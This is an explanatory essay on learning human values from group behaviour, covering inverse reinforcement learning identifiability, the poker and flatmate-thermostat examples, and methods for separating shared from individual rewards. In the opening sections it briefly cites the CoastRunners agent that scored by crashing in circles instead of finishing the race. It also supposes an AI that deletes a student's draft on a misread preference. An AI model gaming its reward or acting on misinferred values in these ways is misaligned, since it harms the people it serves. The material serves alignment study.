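# Learning human values from group behaviour: what disagreement within a group reveals, and how conflicting preferences can be combined

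## Why one person's behaviour leaves their values open, and what a group might add

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. It aims to build AI systems that infer what people care about from evidence, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. Goals written by hand often fail in ways the programmers did not foresee. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles.

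Behaviour is the obvious evidence of a person's values, and computers record much of it. But an action also depends on what the person believes, how well they plan, what they can afford and who is watching. An observer who studies only one person will struggle to separate these influences from the person's values. Comparing several people in the same situation may offer a way to separate them, but the people's values, once known, may still conflict.

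### Values, preferences and reward functions

A *value* is something a person treats as a reason to act or judge one way rather than another, such as thrift or loyalty. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines values similarly, as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", and represents each one by a function that measures how well a given thing accords with it. A person's *value system* is the relative weights they give to different values, so two people who share the same values can still choose differently.

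A *preference* ranks one option over another, in the form "Agent A prefers X to Y" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Preferences are distinct from values, though they are evidence of them. Someone who prefers the bus to the car may care about the climate, hate parking or have lost their licence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI developers for assuming, when they train language models on people's preferences, that those preferences represent values well enough.

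A *reward function* gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is, and researchers use it as a model of what someone wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

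A *shared context*, finally, is a situation that several people face together or in identical form, so that an observer can compare their responses.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a person who plans well leaves an observer with some ambiguity. In the model that Rawat and Rust describe, which economists and machine-learning researchers reached separately, a person in situation s takes action a with probability π(a|s). That probability rises with Q(s,a), the total reward the person can expect from taking a and then carrying on sensibly. With the amount of randomness in the choices set to one unit, any two actions a and a′ satisfy

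log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

The observer can measure the left-hand side, which shows how much better one action is than another but not how good either one is. With ten situations and three actions in each, the behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, while the reward function has 30 unknowns. The reward function is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even ideal, unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

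The reward functions that fit one person's behaviour equally well can differ in a known way. Given any function h that assigns a number to each situation, we can add to the reward for each action the expected h of the next situation, discounted at the person's own rate, and subtract the h of the current one. Over any course of action these extra terms cancel, apart from the h of the starting point, which no choice can alter, so the person would behave identically under either reward function. The two functions can lead to different behaviour only if the world changes so that actions have different consequences. Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every situation, an assumption Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". Watching someone pursue the same goal in changed circumstances can also help.

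Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse because they drop the assumption that the person plans well, and real people often plan badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes competent planning has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. If the observer instead attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasures, they may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

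Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner represents the person's whole way of deciding, including biases and mistakes. It turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and wants to infer R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. A planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives proves this. Observing more behaviour cannot help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows π perfectly. No guess is safe either, because an AI system that picks one of the fitting reward functions and maximises it may fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

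Results like this usually lose their sting once someone adds a preference for simple explanations, the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and find that three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing at all, and just does π.
- The person wants, in every situation, to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
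- The person hates everything they do, and always picks the worst action available.

A programmer can build each of these from π with a few extra lines of code. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much shorter than these. A fourth, more troubling construction starts with the sensible explanation and reverses both the sign of the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, leaving the behaviour unchanged. For example, a chess player who is trying to win makes the same moves as one who is trying to lose but always does the opposite of what that goal requires.

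Given a reasonable programming language, the claim that the absurd explanations are simple is hard to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they only conjecture. They argue that human judgements of bias are very detailed (for example, irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine) and vary with culture and even with the order of questions. But the sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce something as complicated as human behaviour, in which case Occam's razor might favour it over the three absurd ones. The reversed explanation is harder to rule out, because its length differs from the sensible one's by at most a small constant, and which of the two is longer depends on the programming language rather than the person.

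Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want, or about how well they pursue it, that observation alone cannot supply. Later work, including *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), starts from the same point. Shah and colleagues tested how little an observer can assume. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and noted that this does not rule out the sign reversal. They then also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. With simulated people, learning how a person plans worked better than assuming the wrong planner. But the neural network used to approximate the planner was so inaccurate that the resulting loss was much larger than the gain.

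### Alice's call

Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* gives a more ordinary case than theorems about people who want the opposite of everything they pursue. Xavier O'Rourke devised the example. Alice is in the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She has four tens, and only one particular pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has raised, and Alice can either call (match the bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand).

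She may think Bob is very unlikely to hold that one pair, or she may notice how confidently he has been playing and decide that he probably does. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win, hoping that this will put him in a good mood and make him more receptive to her advances later in the evening.

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants to lose to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hand is better | calls | folds |
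| She thinks Bob's hand is better | folds | calls |

If Alice calls, the observer can cross out two of the four combinations. Both beliefs and both motives are still in play.

Watching Alice for longer may not reveal what she wants. If she is mainly interested in Bob, she might still play hard all evening because she thinks he will enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her is also risky, since people have good reasons to lie about poker and sexual attraction. One could object that the set-up is artificially narrow, and that letting Alice raise as well would separate the cases. Armstrong answers that a richer game also allows more possible beliefs and motives.

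A second problem in the example is that losing the hand is only a means for Alice, and an AI system that mistook it for her goal would keep helping her lose at poker. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small constructed case, that even slightly confusing means with goals can produce an AI system that serves the person's real goals very badly.

Alice's friends would probably still guess right, because they bring assumptions about what people are like. Armstrong looks for ways to give an AI system similar assumptions. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* considers using regret and surprise, which suggest that things turned out differently from what the person expected. If Alice calls, loses and swears, that is some evidence that she wanted the money. Some statements also deserve more trust than others. A relaxed, sober person confiding in an impersonal computer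 is more likely to be truthful than a worker with a precarious job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. And people largely agree about when someone is being irrational, for instance when drunk.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* tries to infer Alice's values from the workings of her mind. Suppose Alice runs a small program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and Bob's manner. One version uses only the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, while another uses only Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* one half. Both call in this hand, but someone who can read the code will say that the first is trying to win and the second to lose. The reader still has to decide what each part of the code is for. A number that rises with Bob's confidence might measure the strength of his hand or Alice's suspicion that he is bluffing. Armstrong suggests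 checking how the number changes after Bob shows his cards. In humans, brain scans allow only part of this kind of inspection.

### Watching five people instead of one

All of this treats Alice as a mind on its own. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggested looking beyond the individual mind. The passage suggesting this also appears word for word in a comment of 13 December 2018 under one of Armstrong's posts about Alice.

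In a group of five people who interact closely, a large part of person A's motivation may rest on simulating B, C, D and E, using the same kind of brain they have, adjusted for individual differences. Much of what A seems to want may even be a wish for preferences that fit with other people's. Someone who studies A alone must then work backwards through several layers of simulation. Observing the whole group could in principle be easier, because the observer could learn some "human universals" and some "human specifics". Kulveit compares this to meta-learning, with each person as a task, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it learns each new one quickly.

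The suggestion is only a few sentences long, has no algorithm or experiment behind it, and rests on a picture of the mind that Kulveit presents as a best guess. It also assumes that people turn wants into actions in similar enough ways for lessons about one to apply to the rest. The observer must also know whether the five face the same situation and who has been watching whom, since mutual influence can make separate people look like one.

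Most of what the group adds comes from the likeness between its members. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, suppose all five people share one planner but act differently in the same situation. The planner cannot be the one that ignores the reward function, because then all five would act alike. This rules out one absurd explanation that a single person's behaviour leaves open. The second absurd explanation, that each of the five wants to do exactly what they do, is still possible. So is the sign reversal, because reversing the shared planner and all five reward functions leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. However large the group, the observer still has to make the mild assumption that people mostly go after what they want.

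### Five flatmates and one thermostat

Suppose five flatmates share a thermostat. Over five equally cold evenings, a different flatmate chooses the setting each night, and an AI system records it.

| Flatmate | Setting | Source of the difference | Would choose 20°C if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the dial by five degrees | 25°C | error | someone repainted the numbers |
| Feels the cold more than the others | 23°C | circumstances | they felt the cold as the others do |
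| Pays the heating bill | 17°C | position | all five split the bill |
| Copies the most common setting so far | 17°C | influence | they had to choose first |
| Cares about thrift | 17°C | values | they cared less about thrift |

*Error* is a gap between what people do and what would serve their own aims, caused by a false belief or bad planning. *Circumstances* are facts about people's bodies or surroundings that change what an option does for them. *Position* is a person's role or stake in the outcome, such as whether they would bear the burden. *Influence* is acting a certain way because others have. People differ in *values* when they treat different things as reasons or give the same reasons different weight.

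These distinctions are not sharp. Someone who pays the bill for ten years may come to care about thrift for its own sake, and someone who copies the others may value fitting in. The distinctions still matter when interpreting the recorded settings. Three flatmates chose 17°C, but only one of them did so out of thrift. An AI system that treated settings as values would wrongly conclude that most of the flatmates were thrifty.

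Even if the system avoids that mistake and learns exactly why each flatmate chose as they did, it still needs a way to decide where to set the thermostat. One flatmate needs 23°C to be comfortable and another thinks anything above 17°C is wasteful, and both may be well informed. Learning people's values and settling conflicts between them are separate tasks. A comment under one of Armstrong's posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, distinguishes a method for eliciting preferences from a method for aggregating them, and suggests that a full solution might combine the two.

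The second task needs either an *aggregation rule* or a reason to do without one. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one collective result. More data about the flatmates will not determine which rule to use, but mistakes in the first task can affect the result of the second. If the rule is to take the middle setting of the five, the raw record gives 17°C. Correcting the misreading and letting the copier choose first changes the settings to 20, 23, 17, 20 and 17, so the middle one becomes 20°C. Whether to correct for the bill as well is partly a question of fairness, since somebody has to pay it.

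## How differences in patience or circumstances can reveal a shared goal

Two people who want the same things may still behave differently because one is more patient or they live in different surroundings. These differences can help an observer work out what they want, because many reward functions fit one person's choices, but far fewer fit both people's, and sometimes only one does. However, the observer must already know a lot about the two people, including that they want the same things.

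### What one person leaves open

Suppose each flatmate's room has a storage heater, which charges overnight and gives off its heat the next day. Each day the room is in one of two *states*, warm or cold. Each night the flatmate takes one of two *actions*, charging the heater or leaving it off. A *transition probability*, written T(s′|s,a), is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Here every transition probability is 0 or 1, because charging the heater always makes the next day warm and leaving it off always makes the next day cold.

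The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, measures how much someone cares about later rewards. A reward that arrives tomorrow counts γ times as much as the same reward today, and each further day of delay multiplies its weight by γ again. Someone with γ = 0 considers only tonight, when charging costs money and brings no benefit. With γ = 0.9, a reward a week away counts about 48% as much as one today.

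Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a person's behaviour. Each has the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

π(a|s) is again the probability of action a in state s, and λ measures how random the person's choices are. The function v gives the total discounted reward they can expect from each state onwards, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The logarithm measures how attractive the action is overall. Subtracting the sum removes the attraction due to where the action leads. Adding the final v(s) restores the value of the state itself, which the probabilities don't show.

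Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows π, T, γ and λ, but v can be anything, like the function h in the previous section, which leaves one free number per state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find. Behaviour supplies only |A| − 1 numbers in each state, because the action probabilities must add up to one. In the heater example, there are four rewards to find, and one flatmate's behaviour supplies two numbers.

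An observer could resolve the ambiguity by setting v to the same value everywhere. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect do this, and so treat people as if they cared only about immediate rewards. An observer using such a method would infer that a patient flatmate who charges the heater on most nights enjoys charging it.

### A patient flatmate and an impatient one

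Take an impatient flatmate with γ = 0 and a patient one with γ = 0.9. They have the same reward function, and λ is 1 for both. It helps to work with *log-odds*, meaning the logarithm of the chance of charging divided by the chance of not charging. From the formula,

impatient log-odds = r(s,charge) − r(s,off)

patient log-odds = r(s,charge) − r(s,off) + 0.9 × [v(warm) − v(cold)],

where v belongs to the patient flatmate. Subtracting one line from the other removes the rewards, which leaves

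v(warm) − v(cold) = (patient log-odds − impatient log-odds) / 0.9.

Say the impatient flatmate charges the heater on 27% of nights and the patient one on 69%, whether the room is warm or cold. Their log-odds are about −1 and 0.8. The gap is 1.8, so being in a warm room is worth 2 more than being in a cold one. Putting this back into the formula gives all four rewards, up to a constant that we can choose so that the first entry is zero:

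| | Leave the heater off | Charge the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Cold room | 0 | −1 |
| Warm room | 2 | 1 |

A warm day is worth 2 and charging carries a penalty of 1. An observer can learn the penalty from the impatient flatmate's choices, but nothing about the value of warmth. The patient flatmate's choices reveal only a combination of the two, so the observer needs both flatmates' choices to work out each value separately.

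We can also check whether the flatmates share a reward function. The equation for v(warm) − v(cold) holds in either state, so warm days and cold days give separate estimates of the same quantity. Suppose the patient flatmate charges on 69% of nights when the room is cold but only 50% when it is warm, and the impatient one still charges on 27% of nights. The cold days then give an estimate of 2 and the warm days 1.1. Because these differ, no single reward function produces both people's behaviour, which is evidence that they don't share one.

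It isn't proof, because the observer may have misunderstood one of the flatmates. The patient one might wrongly believe that a warm room sometimes stays warm without charging, and so charge less often on warm days even if both have the same goals.

### When two people are enough

The general argument uses the same subtraction with more states. Each person has their own unknown v. Because they share a reward function, the two versions of the formula must agree for every state and action, which gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two people's situations differ enough, a reward function that fits both of them "either does not exist, or is identified" up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if someone can reshape the true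 reward function in one way that is undetectable in the first environment, and in another way that is undetectable in the second, and get the same function.

"Differ enough" was hard to verify until Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. Write T₁(a) for the table of transition probabilities that the first person faces when taking action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. T₂(a) is the second person's table, and I is the identity matrix. For every action, form the block

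[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks on top of each other. The two people's behaviour determines the shared reward function up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. It can never reach 2|S|, because adding the same amount to every reward changes v₁ and v₂ without changing what anyone does.

If the two people face the same environment and differ only in patience, the condition is simpler. Subtracting every other action's transition table from that of one chosen action, and stacking the differences, must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. This means that people's choices must affect where they end up in enough independent ways. When the condition holds, any two different discount factors are enough. The heater example has only one difference, and its two rows are the same up to sign and scale, so the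 matrix has rank 1, as required for two states.

Differences in surroundings can also reveal a shared goal. Suppose two flatmates are equally patient, both with γ = 0.9, but one has a draughty room where charging the heater produces a warm day only half the time. With the rewards above, this flatmate charges the heater on just under half of nights, compared with 69% for the other. An observer who knows about the draught can again work out that a warm day is worth 2.

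Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on simulated agents. In a ten-by-ten grid, they observed two agents with the same discount factor whose moves went wrong at different rates, and recovered the reward function up to a constant. They could also do this when the agents differed only in their discount factors. The condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions.

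What an observer can learn can depend heavily on which surroundings it sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Teaching in one grid gave a reward function that worked in both, but teaching in the other left an ambiguity that no amount of extra feedback there could remove. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the observer choose its environment. It first watches an expert in each available environment, then picks the one it expects to provide the most new information. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. It suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction is easy. An observer can't rearrange flatmates' lives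 in this way, but Rolland and colleagues suggest that it could instead watch one person adapt as their surroundings change over time.

The rank condition also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but real records are noisy. With 100 nights of records for each flatmate, the estimate of 2 for a warm day has a standard error of roughly 0.35 if their discount factors are 0 and 0.9, but about 6 if they are 0.85 and 0.9. The condition holds in both cases, but the second estimate is useless. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the condition for observers who have only estimates of the transition probabilities.

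### Things that nobody's choices affect

Observing more people doesn't reveal some parts of a reward function. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its changes depend only on its own previous value, and not on anyone's actions or the rest of the state. The weather is an example. They proved that no number of observed people determines the reward function, even up to a constant, if the state includes such a variable.

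The heater example shows why. Suppose the flatmates love frosty mornings. This adds the same bonus to every action on a frosty day, and no action makes frost more likely, so they would behave identically if they hated frost.

Often the observer only wants to predict what people would do in new surroundings, which can be possible even without identifying their reward function. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid in which wind pushes the agent about. After watching four agents, each with its own pattern of winds, they still could not identify the reward function. But any reward function that fitted all four led to the best behaviour under other wind patterns, and watching a fifth agent added nothing. They found something similar in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification,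 yet watching two firms was enough to predict the behaviour of a third whose productivity was far more volatile.

In the same model, they then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. This assumption allowed them to determine the weights exactly, because it ruled out any direct reward for high productivity.

Such predictions are safe only while no one can control the variable. If an AI system became able to change it, the flatmates' past behaviour would not show whether they wanted it changed.

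### When nobody knows how patient people are

So far the observer has known both discount factors. In practice, according to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume a value for the discount factor, although they can estimate it if people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions and rewards that satisfy certain restrictions.

An observer can guess someone's patience wrongly and see no sign of the error. Suppose the observer thinks the patient flatmate has γ = 0.45 rather than 0.9. The same gap of 1.8 now implies that a warm day is worth 4. Warm and cold days still give consistent results, and the inferred reward function still fits both flatmates perfectly. But an AI system relying on it would run an electric fan heater at a cost of 3 a day for warmth worth only 2.

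*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. One of its examples is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The paper shows that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward function that fits every expert, or there may be exactly one (up to a constant), which may not be the true one.

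The second outcome is the worrying one, and it was common with only two experts. In a small simulated task, with discount factors varied in steps of 0.01, every pair of different values had a reward function that fitted. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly, and an agent that followed one of those in new versions of the task lost, on average, more than half the reward it could have earned.

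In all three of Yao and colleagues' simulated tasks, adding a third expert left only the true combination of discount factors consistent with the experts' behaviour. Each extra expert adds |S||A| equations but only about |S| unknowns, so wrong combinations soon produce contradictions.

I would not expect differences in patience or circumstances to reveal a shared goal in every case. In the heater example, halving every flatmate's discount factor and doubling the value of a warm day leaves all their choices unchanged, however many flatmates there are.

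Yao and colleagues also built two algorithms that search for the discount factors and the reward function together. A simple extension of an older method had failed because it gave two experts the same discount factor, even though they behaved differently and were assumed to share a goal. One new algorithm is for experts who always take the best action, and it searches for a reward function that separates the experts as clearly as possible. The other allows for some randomness in the experts' choices.

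Both algorithms put the experts in the right order of patience but did not recover the exact discount factors. In one task the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the algorithm that allows for randomness returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. Only the true values fitted the experts' behaviour exactly, but this algorithm accepts any close match, so it can return other values. An observer may therefore learn which of two doctors is more short-sighted without learning by how much. The learned reward functions mostly worked well in new versions of the tasks, with average losses of 4% or less, but one had a loss of 21%.

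People also differ in skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect people, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best behaviour. Each person's behaviour rules out some reward functions, so adding people can only narrow the possibilities, and the method can work even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. The observer has to know each person's limit in advance, as with a discount factor.

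### Whether the goal is really shared

These methods use differences in people's patience, surroundings and skill, but they require everyone to have the same reward function.

That requires more than shared values. A flatmate who gets cold easily benefits more from a warm room, and a flatmate who pays the heating bill loses more by charging the heater. Their reward functions differ from the other flatmates' even if everyone cares equally about comfort and thrift. An observer could try to write the rewards in terms of comfort and money instead of warm rooms and charged heaters, but would then need to know how cold each person feels and what each person pays.

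The check on warm and cold days can miss this. Suppose a warm day is worth 2 to the impatient flatmate and 5 to the patient one, and charging costs each of them 1. The impatient flatmate still charges on 27% of nights, because tomorrow's warmth doesn't count for them. The patient one now charges on 97%. Warm and cold days both give an estimate of 5, so the check finds no discrepancy, and the observer wrongly concludes that a warm day is worth 5 to both flatmates.

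The same holds for any number of states. Whenever two people face the same transition probabilities but have different discount factors, the equations can still be satisfied however much the two disagree about how good it is to be in particular states. For any function k of the state, multiplying the left half of Rolland and colleagues' matrix by γ₂k and the right half by −γ₁k cancels the transition terms and leaves (γ₂ − γ₁)k for every action. A disagreement that depends only on the state therefore looks exactly like a difference in v.

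An observer can detect other kinds of disagreement in larger problems. The heater has four equations, three of them independent, which leaves one spare equation as a check. A grid with 100 states and four actions has 201 spare equations, and two people with unrelated goals would be very unlikely to satisfy them all by chance. But the disagreements that go undetected are about which states of the world are good, and those are often the ones an observer most wants to find.

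A third person can expose them. If a third flatmate has γ = 0.5 and values a warm day at 2, they charge on half of nights. Comparing them with the impatient flatmate gives an estimate of 2, which contradicts the estimate of 5. This only works if the observer is sure that the third flatmate's γ is 0.5. If it were 0.2, the same behaviour would fit a warm day being worth 5. In this example, caring little about warmth produces the same choices as caring little about tomorrow.

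Beliefs cause a similar problem, since the formula uses the same transition probabilities for what happens and for what the person expects to happen. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers could do this because they could reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game. We can't make a similar assumption about the flatmates, because their goals are what we are trying to infer.

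All the experiments on shared goals described here used simulated people who plan well apart from some randomness. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans don't follow this idealised model. They extend their results to other mathematical forms of randomness but leave open whether any of these matches real behaviour better. Yao and colleagues leave for future work the case in which people differ in both patience and goals, which is probably the usual case among flatmates.

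## Separating what a group shares from what is individual

People in the same group usually share some of what they want but not all of it. A model can allow for this by giving each person's reward function a common part and a personal part:

r_i = r_shared + d_i

Here r_i is the reward function of person i, r_shared is the same for everyone, and d_i is that person's deviation from it.

This helps when each person supplies little data. Suppose a hundred tenants have identical storage heaters. A warm day is worth 2 to them on average, and individual tenants vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 1. After a few nights, an AI system estimates that a warm day is worth 6 to a new tenant, with a standard error of 2. So high a figure is probably mostly noise. If the variation and the noise both follow normal distributions, the system should give the tenant's own record a weight of

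1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

and the group average the remaining 0.8, which gives an estimate of 2.8. The typical error is then about 0.9, compared with 2 for the tenant's record alone and 1 for the group average alone. As the record grows and its standard error falls to 0.5, its weight rises to 0.8. If it still points to 6, the estimate becomes 5.2.

Statisticians call this partial pooling. It misjudges people with unusual preferences at first. If a warm day really is worth 6 to the new tenant, the system will underheat their room until it has seen enough of their behaviour.

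### Where the common part ends

Behaviour can at best reveal each person's r_i. It can't show how to divide r_i in two, because we can add any amount to r_shared and subtract the same amount from every d_i without changing anyone's reward function. Suppose a warm day is worth 2 to each of four tenants and 7 to a fifth. Both of these splits fit perfectly:

| Assumption | Shared part | Deviation of the first four | Deviation of the fifth |
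|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations average zero | 3 | −1 each | +4 |
| Deviations are as small as possible in total, ignoring sign | 2 | 0 each | +5 |

The choice of split matters if the system uses the shared part to make decisions. It would pay 2.5 a day to heat a common room under the first split but not under the second. "Small deviations" is also ambiguous, since minimising the sum of their *squares* gives 3 again, which is not the value of any of the five tenants. I prefer the second split as a description of what these tenants have in common, but nothing in their behaviour favours it.

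### One task, several styles

An early design split rewards into shared and individual parts by assuming that personal deviations are small. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) considered people who pursue the same task in different styles. For example, tennis players all try to win, but some rush the net and others wait for mistakes. Each style's reward function combines a shared task reward with a weighted style reward.

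One neural network represents the reward for the shared task, and a separate network represents the reward for each individual style. The system trains a robot to imitate each style, while the reward networks learn to give high scores to human demonstrations and low scores to the robot's imitations. The system also penalises large style rewards, which moves whatever the styles have in common into the task network. This transfer of common knowledge from several networks into one is called *distillation*.

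Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart. The task was to keep the pole upright, and the 20 artificial styles included leaning it left and right. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, against 0.51 for an older method that did not separate task from style. For a simulated one-legged robot that could hop or crawl, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

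The differences between styles helped separate the task from individual habits, because some demonstrations leaned left and others leaned right, and the task can't include both. If every demonstrator had leaned left, the penalty would have made the lean part of the task reward. The method therefore treats a habit or mistake common to the whole group as a shared goal.

The method also requires a style label for each demonstration. In one test, ten students guided a robot arm through table-tennis strokes, and the researchers told them which of three strokes to use. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls fed to it. Because the researchers chose the strokes, the test doesn't show that the method can find people's own preferences.

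### Learning common sense from many tasks

The split is easier if one part is already known. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, imagined a household robot with chores such as mopping floors. A programmer can write a reward for a clean floor fairly easily, but it is harder to write one for everything else the robot should do, such as handling delicate objects with care and closing cupboard doors. The researchers called this second part the *common-sense reward*, assumed it was the same for every task, and tried to learn it from expert demonstrations.

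They used a simulated robot arm and two very simple kinds of common sense, one of which was to move at a certain speed. Learning the reward function from a single task failed. The agent that trained alongside the reward function moved at the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished function did not. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

Varying the position of the target within one task helped a little. New agents then reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed on new targets in that task, but only 20 to 50% on other tasks. Training on several different tasks raised the correlation on an unseen task to 0.88.

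Glazer and colleagues pooled data across tasks rather than people. To use the same design for a group, an observer would need to know each person's individual part in advance. Sometimes this is possible, as when a tenancy agreement states who pays for the heating, but the individual part is usually what the observer is trying to learn. The results also suggest that observing more people in the same situation may be a poor substitute for observing more varied situations. A system that observed a hundred tenants with identical heaters could learn a reward function that works only for that heater.

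### Shared meanings and personal weights

Two people may agree about which actions are cautious and still disagree about how much caution matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, build their model on this distinction. The group shares the *meaning* of each value, which is a reward function R_v that scores every action by how well it accords with value v. What differs is each person's value system, a set of weights w. Person j's reward for action a in situation s is

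R_j(s,a) = Σ w_jv R_v(s,a),

where the sum runs over the values, and each person's weights are positive and add up to one.

One of their test cases is a simulated firefighter with two values, *professionalism* (following best practice) and *proximity* (saving lives at all costs). The table shows the scores for three actions during a fierce fire in a building the firefighter knows little about. The last three columns give the totals for firefighters who put a weight of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.2 on professionalism and the rest on proximity.

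| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Weight 0.9 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out more about the fire | 1.0 | −0.5 | **0.85** | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | **0.62** | 0.32 |
| Evacuate someone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.58 | **0.88** |

If only the next step counts, each firefighter has a different best action, even though all three agree on every score. Containing the fire is best for any weight between about 0.67 and 0.78, so observing this choice alone narrows a firefighter's weight only to that range.

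Overall choices alone can't separate meanings from weights. For example, doubling every proximity score and halving everyone's weight on proximity would leave all choices unchanged. The system therefore asks each person several questions about the same two courses of action: which they prefer overall, which is more professional, and which does more for proximity. The answers about single values show how the group ranks actions on each value, but they don't fix the units of the scores, so a weight of 0.7 means little on its own. One person's weight can still be compared with another's, because both use the same units.

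The system doesn't learn separate weights for every person. It groups people into *clusters*, each with one set of weights, by repeating two steps:

1. **Assignment:** put each person in the cluster whose weights best reproduce their overall preferences.
2. **Update:** adjust each cluster's weights and the shared meanings to fit the answers better. Getting the meanings right takes priority, and an extra term pushes the clusters apart.

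This procedure can settle on a poor grouping, so the system at first keeps several candidate groupings and randomly changes some of them. It then learns a way of acting for each cluster and asks people to compare examples of the resulting behaviour. These extra questions matter because a reward function that fits a fixed set of comparisons may still lead to bad behaviour.

Two measures show how well the result fits. *Representativeness* is the share of a person's overall preferences that their cluster's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone. *Coherence* is the share of people's judgements about a single value that the shared meaning of that value reproduces. Both equal 1 for a perfect fit.

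Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers who valued achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. They used no human data.

| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| True value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found over ten runs | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Average representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
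| Average coherence for each value | 0.967 and 0.951 | 0.886, 0.883 and 0.748 |

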